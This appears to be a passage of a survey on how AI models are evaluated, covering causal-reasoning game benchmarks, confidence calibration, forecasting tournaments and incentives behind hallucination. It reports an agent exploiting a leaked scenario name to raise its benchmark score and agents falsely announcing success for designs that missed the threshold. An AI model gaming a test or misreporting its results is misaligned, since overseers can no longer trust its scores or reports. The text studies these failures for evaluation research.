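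It is doubtful whether those two scenarios measure causal understanding. In one, antenna armour helps in one kind of weather and hurts in the other, and storms affect 70% of the test flights but only 30% of the final ones. According to the published equations, the best design for the test flights would save about 79% of drones there but only about 51% of the final fleet, less than the 55% needed to win. An agent could understand the mechanism perfectly and still lose, because the published prompt contains no warning that the weather will change. A cautious agent could have won, however, since the equations give 65% survival in any weather with 15 units of antenna armour and the strongest engine armour. In the other scenario, all 30 models scored between 31% and 35%, although their results elsewhere differed widely.

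A fixed design with maximum armour on every part wins four of the six interference scenarios in the table without any experiments, so a high survival rate in these scenarios doesn't show that the agent found the cause.

For this reason, Chen and colleagues also had three language models grade the agents' reports. Of the 16 available points, 11 are for causal reasoning: 5 for identifying the mechanism, 4 for rejecting the misleading correlation and 2 for a testable explanation with several steps. On each of these criteria, only 5–7% of sessions got full credit and 87–92% got none. Even the antenna runs with the highest survival averaged 0.42 out of 1 for identifying the mechanism.

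The graders may have been too harsh. Chen and colleagues print the grading of three sessions in detail, and in one of them the grader gave no causal credit because it had not received the description of the true mechanism. They don't report how often this happened. But the agents' choices also suggest poor understanding. In 9.7% of 504 antenna sessions, the agent tried 5 units of antenna armour or fewer and then submitted a design with at least 10. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in one session after seeing 70% survival with 5 units.

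Understanding the mechanism also protects an agent from being misled by luck. If a design's true survival rate is 70%, a batch of 20 drones will still show 85% or more about one time in nine. An agent that tests ten such designs has a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one result that good, and if it picks the design with the best batch, that design will probably do worse later. Chen and colleagues looked at runs with survival rates of 75–85% during testing. On average, the final fleet did 3.0 points better than the test drones when the report earned causal credit, and 4.5 points worse when it didn't.

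Removing the selection bias from the records raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5% when models acted over many turns, and from 65.4% to 72.6% when they wrote a single program to play the game. Chen and colleagues suggest that the bias hurts agents more when they act over many turns because one biased conclusion leads to the next badly chosen experiment, but the two gains differ by only 1.5 points. Biased records can also be worse than none. In both the antenna and the interference scenario, agents acting over many turns did about 4 points better without any records than with the biased ones. Models that wrote a single program did almost no better without the records.

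More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal reasoning setting, 67.8% at the high setting and 65.4% at the highest. Better software around the model helped more. Average survival across five models rose from 60.5% to 67.4% when they ran in OpenCode, a coding-agent program that lets them keep notes and write their own analysis code.

Some agents also looked for shortcuts. An early version of the game revealed the scenario's internal name through its software interface, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly inferred from one such name that conditions would change before the final flight. Using the leaked name raised survival by 18.5 points on average. Chen and colleagues fixed the leak and took their main results from the corrected version. An agent's claim of success is also poor evidence that it succeeded. Even in the corrected version, agents in 39 sessions claimed success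 for designs that clearly missed the threshold. GLM-4.7, for example, declared its mission complete before it saw the result, and only 50.1% of its drones survived.

Performance on CausalGame correlates only weakly with performance on other benchmarks. The highest correlation MBZUAI reports is 0.48, with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Correlations with tests of coding, reasoning and long documents are all below 0.35. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing tests largely fail to measure causal thinking. But random variation in the scores also weakens correlations, and many of the models are only a few points apart. Even scores from the two ways of playing CausalGame correlate at only 0.65.

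### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests agents on 135 unfamiliar computer games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or even the goal, so it must find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed the first time they encountered them.

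The score measures how quickly the agent learns. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% on a level, and one that needs more than five times as many has to stop. Later levels count more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The best model at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. An agent would get this score if it completed only the first level in one out of every thirteen games, using as many actions as a person, and no levels in the others.

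ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to see why two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, still failed. The models often noticed what an action did but not how it served the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to reproduce the target pattern. In another, it completed the first level with the false theory that a click teleports the active character. That theory then kept it from learning that the second level required pushing objects. A test that recorded only whether it passed the first level would have missed the mistake.

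By autumn, the best models had almost perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, then GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November, it lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Most other models are far behind, such as Grok 4.7 at 10.05%.

The test conditions account for part of this rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when only the notes it chose to write carried over between turns, which is closer to the conditions at launch. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long histories. Keeping the reasoning matters because an agent that forgets why it rejected a theory may have to test it again. The results page doesn't give the conditions for each score, but GPT-6's 99.95% is close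 to the higher figure. Even so, a rise from below 1% to 62.7% in about five months is a large improvement.

GPT-6 Astra also learned faster than people. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes described the games as short symbolic rules, along with object positions and the order of planned actions. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs that simulated a game and checked their predictions against what happened. This is more direct evidence of a world model than good play alone, because anyone can read the model and see how the agent used it.

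ARC Prize thinks Astra meets the benchmark's original challenge of efficiently building causal models of new environments and reaching goals without instructions. But it does not consider the result proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Targeted practice may also have contributed to the scores. ARC Prize warned in its own paper that developers could train models on huge numbers of similar games, and it suspected that something like this had happened with its earlier puzzles. The scores come from games that are not public, so memorising solutions would not be enough, but practice with similar games could still help.

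### Exploring before the question, and inferring without exploring

An agent can win a game knowing only what it needed to win. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called WorldTest that avoids this problem. The agent first explores an environment without any reward and can restart it at any time. It knows what type of task will follow, but not the details. It then has to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when one of the rules has changed, or reach a given arrangement of objects.

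AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, which gives 129 tasks. Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on every type of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, chosen to represent an engaged participant, while each model had only one attempt.

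People and models explored differently. Restarting allows a controlled comparison, because an agent can repeat the same actions from the same starting point and change only one of them. People restarted at least once in every environment, and their actions after a restart closely resembled their actions before it. Claude 4 Sonnet did not restart at all in 31 of the 43 environments. The models also tended to keep the rules they had learned even when later observations contradicted them. Warrier and colleagues caution that they have not shown that restarting caused the better performance. Showing this would require an experiment, such as forcing some agents to restart.

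*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether models can draw the right conclusions from experiments that someone else chose. It gives a model tables of results from interventions on a small SCM whose variables are all either 0 or 1. The model has to write a formula, such as "$Y$ = not $R$", for each variable that has causes in the system. A program then checks whether the formulas reproduce the given results and correctly predict the results of new interventions. A formula written differently from the SCM's own still gets full credit if it gives the correct results.

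When the causal order of the variables was hidden, GPT-5.4 reproduced all the given results in 63% of 250 problems, but only in 29% did it also correctly predict the results of every new intervention. It was good at finding individual causal links, with an F1 score of 0.89, but found the complete set in only 28% of problems. A mostly correct set of links is often not enough, because one wrong link can make a prediction wrong.

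Some of the failures are due to the limited data. Two search programs that Batzoglou used for comparison reproduced the given results in at least 90% of the same problems, but got everything right in only 54% and 62%. Several SCMs can fit the same limited set of experiments, and only another experiment can then decide between them. GPT-5.4 could not run more experiments or use tools. An agent that can write code could use its own search program, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents could do.

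### Why one test fell so quickly

The models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 are not the ones that failed CausalGame, so the scores do not yet show that agents can learn the rules of a tidy game but still can't cope with the noise and bias of real research. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% in CausalGame and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 65.4%, and both scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models might do better at the drone game, but CausalGame's *Leaderboard* does not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

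The tests still differ in how easily an agent can identify causes and in the feedback it gets. In ARC-AGI-3, nothing changes until the agent acts, so any change after an action is an effect of it, and one observation establishes what the action does in that situation. In CausalGame, a batch of 20 drones gives only a rough estimate, and the records suggest a false explanation before the first experiment. An ARC-AGI-3 agent finds out when it has completed a level and can use what it learned on the next one, whereas a CausalGame agent submits a single final drone design.

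Noise and hidden variables can't fully explain the difficulty. *ReplaySCM* has neither, yet GPT-5.4 failed most of its problems. In AutumnBench, 17 of the 43 environments involve chance, and the models did better in those than in the predictable ones. This comparison is not conclusive, because the two groups may differ in other ways. There is clearer evidence that misleading records make the problems harder. Removing the selection bias raised CausalGame scores by 7 to 9 points, although the average stayed below the winning threshold.

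Running the newest models on CausalGame would show how much of the failure was due to the models' age. Survival has little room to improve in the antenna scenarios, so better evidence would come from the models' reports and whether they start by checking the records with a test flight. The interference scenarios leave more room for improvement, but graders would need to confirm that an agent had found the interference rather than just putting maximum armour on everything.

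## Do the probabilities that models state match how often they are right?

Some of the agents in CausalGame announced success for drone designs that clearly missed the threshold. We can't tell from a few false announcements whether a model is generally too sure of itself. We need its probability for each of many answers, and there are several ways to get one.

### How to get a probability from a language model

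For multiple-choice questions, the simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to take the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. If they are 0.54, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09, their sum is 0.90, so the confidence in A is 0.54/0.90, or 60%.

Token probabilities are less useful elsewhere. A model that answers in free text may split its probability between "Paris" and "The answer is Paris", so a low probability for each wording doesn't imply doubt about the city. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model reasons before it answers and its reasoning contains "therefore the answer should be C", the answer token is almost certain to be "C", however bad the reasoning was. Some models don't provide token probabilities.

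We can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this verbalised confidence needs only one response and no access to the network. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that it may depend on the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning. A later section examines whether the number agrees with the network's internal confidence. People who use a chatbot usually have no other indication of how reliable an answer is, so the number's accuracy matters however the model produces it.

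The right probability also depends on when we ask for it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence that it can solve a question, stated before reasoning, from its confidence in a particular answer, stated afterwards. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, it should say 60% before an attempt. After an attempt in which it has checked its result, 95% might be right.

A third method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, refined this into semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning before it measures their spread. Suppose that we ask a model ten times when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened:

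| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | "1932" (3), "It opened in 1932" (2), "The year was 1932" (1), "The bridge opened in 1932" (1) | 0.7 |
| 1923 | "1923" (2) | 0.2 |
| 1930 | "1930" (1) | 0.1 |

To form the groups, a second model checks for each pair of answers whether each implies the other. The entropy of shares $p_i$ is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is 0 if all the answers fall into one group and grows as they spread out. If we treated the six wordings as six different answers, the entropy would be 1.70. Grouping by meaning gives

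$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80$$

A model that gave the year 1932 in ten different wordings would have an entropy of 2.30 by wording but 0 by meaning.

The share of answers in the largest group, here 70%, can serve as a probability, unlike entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. With ten samples, that share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. More samples would reduce this error, but they wouldn't reveal a mistake the model has learned thoroughly. If it wrongly answered 1923 every time, its semantic entropy would be zero.

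### Measurement errors

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 86 right. The standard error of the share of right answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

so a perfectly calibrated model would get between 84 and 96 right about 95% of the time. The result is compatible with perfect calibration. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 answers at that level of confidence.

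Another problem with expected calibration error is that its value depends on how we sort the answers into bins. If the bins are too wide, errors can cancel out. For example, a model might state 95% confidence for half of its answers and 55% for the rest, but get 75% right in both halves. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%, so the measured error would be zero. With one bin for each half, we would measure the true error of 0.20.

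If the bins contain too few answers, chance inflates the measured calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 answers, ten at each of the levels 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Chance alone will produce a gap in most of the ten bins, and the expected calibration error will average about 0.10. With 10,000 answers, it would average about 0.01. So we can't directly compare error figures from studies with different numbers of questions or bins.

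Calibration figures also mean little without the accuracy. A model that attaches 95% to every answer has a calibration error of 0.25 on a test where it gets 70% right, and 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right. A more capable model can therefore look better calibrated without having become any better at recognising its mistakes. That ability is called discrimination, and we can separate it from calibration by splitting the Brier score. If group $k$ contains the $n_k$ answers with stated probability $f_k$, of which a share $o_k$ are right, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of right answers among all $N$, then

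$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, the second is the reward for discrimination, and the third depends only on the share of answers that were right. The overconfident forecaster in the first section scores 0.045 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.245. The informed forecaster has the same reward for discrimination but no penalty, and so scores 0.200. The forecaster who always said 40% has no reward or penalty and scores 0.240.

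Another common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). A value of 0.5 means the stated confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The overconfident forecaster and the informed forecaster both score 17/24, or about 0.71, because AUROC depends only on how the forecasts rank the claims.

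### Before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that the token probabilities of large pretrained models matched their accuracy well on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. This is plausible because pretraining minimises the log score, which is a proper scoring rule.

Post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error of 0.007 for the pretrained GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 0.074 after post-training. This is probably because reinforcement learning rewards good answers rather than accurate probabilities. If answer A has a 60% chance of being right and each right answer earns a point, the best policy is to answer A every time. Training then pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, even though A still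 has only a 60% chance of being right.

Michael and colleagues suggest that the confidence models state in words may also become less well calibrated, because human raters may prefer answers that sound sure. But in their comparison on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than the token probabilities, which tended to be higher.

### Reasoning models

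The same study, which the researchers registered in advance, measured the confidence that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where they got 58.6% right on average, and underconfident on easier questions about science and short reading passages.

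Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence follows difficulty only loosely. A model that gave 80% confidence to every answer, for example, would be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The nine-point gap therefore depends on how hard the questions were, and an easier set could have made the same models look underconfident.

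Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have reached, and the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables, which avoids the sampling error of counting right answers. On average, the models were overconfident at the one-year margin, where they stated 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%, and underconfident at the 20-year margin, where they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

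| | Stated confidence | Actual probability | Calibration error | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| *Average of 5 reasoning models* | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
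| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| *Average of 6 chat models* | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |

The last column shows how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A slope of 0 is ideal, and a slope of about 1, like Claude Haiku 3's, means that the model hardly lowers its confidence on harder questions. The reasoning models had slopes much closer to 0 than the chat models did. Better accuracy doesn't explain this, because both groups guessed about equally well. (The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time.) The reasoning models also distinguished easy questions from hard ones more reliably. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for them and 0.48 for the chat models.

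This doesn't prove that reasoning itself caused the improvement, since some of the chat models were older or much smaller. Life expectancy is also an unusually favourable subject, because the information in the question determines the difficulty and the models may have seen the tables in training. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less well on mathematics problems, where a model has to notice its own errors. They sampled ten answers per question from three small open reasoning models. The models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, and they gave high confidence even to most of their wrong answers.

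Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning improves calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how confident experts were in statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When the reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar task about what causes cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. These figures compare the model's answers with experts' confidence, so they don't measure how often the model's own answers were right.

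*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that the models got wrong however long they reasoned. On these questions, calibration error grew by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for a Claude model between the low and high reasoning settings. When every answer is wrong, calibration error is the average stated confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers as they reasoned more. But this selection leaves out the questions on which more reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the result doesn't show whether calibration got worse overall.

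*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports the opposite effect on problems that have several solutions, all of which the model has to find. As the problems got harder and models missed more solutions, those that reasoned briefly stayed confident, while those that reasoned at length became less confident. This may be because a longer search keeps finding new solutions, which is evidence that the first list was incomplete. Thinking longer about how sure the IPCC was produces more arguments but no such evidence. If that's right, more reasoning should help calibration where a model can check its work, and may harm it elsewhere.

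Most people who use chatbots never ask for a probability and see only how sure the answer sounds. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how its staff tested this more ordinary kind of use by putting the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. One of the five criteria for judging answers, transparency, included whether the answer communicated uncertainty. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A test like this can't measure calibration, which requires probabilities, but it does show that a confidently worded answer may change the next day.

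### Forecasting tournaments

In most of these tests, the right answers already existed when developers trained the models. A model may be rightly sure of an answer because it remembers it, which reveals little about how it handles things it can't know. Forecasting avoids this problem because, as Epoch AI points out, questions about events that haven't happened yet can't have leaked into the training data. But forecasting questions vary in difficulty, so a good record may just reflect easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) concludes that we can only judge forecasters against one another.

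The forecasting website Metaculus runs such a comparison, called FutureEval. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Developers enter bots, which search for news and submit probabilities within an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records get three days for each question and can discuss it among themselves. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, then combines the forecasts of each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the bot team gave the actual outcome a probability of $b$ and the professionals gave it $h$, the bots' score is

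$$100 \times \ln\frac{b}{h}$$

An average of −20 means that where the professionals gave the actual outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it about 41%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
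| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap is equivalent to giving 49.9% where the professionals gave 50%, and if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The change from spring to summer was not significant either, but the improvement since 2025 is large. The interval narrowed sharply between spring 2025 and spring 2026 although the number of questions hardly changed (93 and 99), so the two teams' forecasts on individual questions must have become much more alike.

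The best individual people still outperform the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are also much weaker than the top ten, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, and the higher-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points against other bots with higher reasoning and 4.6 in its standard version. These scores derive from the log score, so a model can't raise its expected score by overstating its confidence. But the published scores don't separate calibration from discrimination, so more reasoning could have slightly worsened calibration while improving discrimination by more.

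They also don't measure the probability that a model would state if someone just asked it for one. Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and submit a combination of the results. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, also combines several runs, according to its maker. Bot makers disagree about whether to recalibrate the forecasts afterwards. The tournament shows that people can build excellent forecasters out of language models, but a probability that comes straight from a chatbot, without this processing, may be less reliable.

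In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete with the site's ordinary users. Its rankings can mislead because most people answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* ranks one of Metaculus's own bots 23rd of 539 entrants in autumn 2025, but only 23rd of the 42 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Specialised bots have since moved to the top. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the cup as a case where AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, considers such results more like exhibition matches than rigorous comparisons.

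### ForecastBench and the price of a prediction

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whom earlier tournaments identified as unusually accurate. The AI systems trailed by 0.017 Brier points when Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that the gap would close in November 2026. It closed earlier than that, after about half a year. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

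The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, on different questions from those that current systems face, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity and expects the new round to repeat the flaws of the last one. It has not found language models to equal superforecasters in its own work with clients, though it admits that this sample is small.

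A more specific objection is that entrants can copy the market price on half of the benchmark. The questions in that half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability, and entrants receive the current price with each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with a program that only copied the price. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, 442 scored worse than the program. None beat it by a margin that remained statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

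A system that only copied the market's forecasts would be about as well calibrated as the market, and as good at separating events that happen from events that don't, without using any judgement of its own. Matching the superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can weigh evidence by itself. This objection doesn't apply to the other half of the benchmark, where a program generates the questions from records such as economic statistics and share prices. AI systems matched the superforecasters on that half in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July in the preliminary results. These questions suit AI systems because good forecasts depend mostly on looking up past data and calculating how often something happened.

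### Forecasts that contradict each other

Tournaments have to wait for events to happen. Consistency checks can reveal some errors at once, because the probabilities of related events must obey certain rules:

- The probabilities of an event and of its negation add up to 1.
- An event by the end of 2027 can't be more probable than the same event by the end of 2028.
- Two events together can't be more probable than either alone.
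- The probability of $A$ and $B$ together equals $P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$.

Suppose that a model gives a 60% probability that a company will go bankrupt this year and, in a separate conversation, 50% that it will survive. If the model treated these numbers as fair prices for bets that pay 1 unit each, it would pay 1.10 for two bets of which exactly one will win, a certain loss of 0.10. The contradiction also makes the forecasts less accurate. Their Brier penalties add up to 0.41 if the company goes bankrupt and 0.61 if it survives. Changing the forecasts to 55% and 45% would reduce these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. In general, if two such forecasts add up to 1 plus or minus $d$, adjusting both equally so that they add up to 1 reduces the total penalty by $d^2/2$, whatever happens.

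Testers have to ask the model each question separately, because otherwise it can subtract its first answer from 1. Passing the test proves little by itself, since a model that answered 50% to every question and its negation would never violate the first rule. Failures are still informative. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) found that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This makes consistency useful for judging forecasts about the distant future, when testers can't wait for the outcomes.

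The fourth rule involves a conditional probability. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on conditional questions about a year earlier, and the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

Even a perfect conditional forecast would not show a decision-maker what an action would cause. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be weak if the Democrats win the next American election. The answer may be "probably" only because a weak economy makes voters turn against the governing Republicans. The economy before the election is then a confounder, and the forecast gives $P(y \mid x)$ where a voter would want $P(y \mid do(x))$. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened if the other party had won a real election, so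 those at the institute are turning to *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

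## Do models decline to answer when they do not know?

Someone who is only 30% sure of an answer can state that probability or decline to answer. How developers score models affects whether the models learn to say "I don't know" when they should.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, a student who guesses may gain a point and loses nothing by trying. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

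OpenAI's blog post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below add what each model would score per 100 questions if it lost 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
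| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence that the tester wants the model to have before it answers. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

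$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

so answering pays only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, and one with a 70% chance has $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$. With $t = 0$ there is no penalty, and we are back to ordinary accuracy.

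Few tests give models credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a fair answer that contains false claims.

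The incentive to guess is weaker in some tests than in others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that guessing raises the expected score on a multiple-choice test even if the model knows nothing, but on a test with open answers it does so only if the model has some idea of the answer. Guessing can also be useful when the guess is easy to check. A programmer can run a doubtful software patch to see whether it works, but a reader usually can't check an invented date so easily.

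A bigger problem for the argument is that models from companies facing the same leaderboards behave very differently. In one 2025 test, discussed below, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The behaviour of OpenAI's models also changed between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Leaderboards do give developers an incentive to build models that guess, but developers can evidently resist it.

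### Errors that come from pretraining

Models produce falsehoods before anyone has graded their answers, so scoring can't fully explain them. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to some errors even if the training text contains none.

Birthdays show why. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model can know only the birthdays in its training text. Suppose the text states a birthday ten million times, and two million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimator devised by Alan Turing uses the share of such one-off cases, here 20%, as the approximate chance that the next case will be new. So in more text of the same kind, about 20% of the birthdays would belong to people the model has never read about. A model that imitates the text well will state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

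The exact result is that, with at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $sr$ is the share of one-off cases, $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday) and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model departs from the training text in the total probability it gives to the responses it treats as likely. In our example, the bound is about 15% if $\delta$ is zero.

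Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its log score by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large, since people don't write like that. Errors are therefore inevitable only for a model that still imitates its training text. Post-training can teach a model to decline instead. Its probabilities would then match the training text less well, but the confidence it states in its answers could still be well calibrated.

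One objection is about what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory defines a fact as anything that the source of the training documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 theorem mostly avoids this problem because it lets us choose which plausible statements count as errors, as long as none of them appear in the training text.

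The bound also fails to explain a well-known kind of hallucination, in which chatbots invent books and articles. Authors publicise their work, so most real titles should appear in the training text many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

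### Knowledge and guessing in current models

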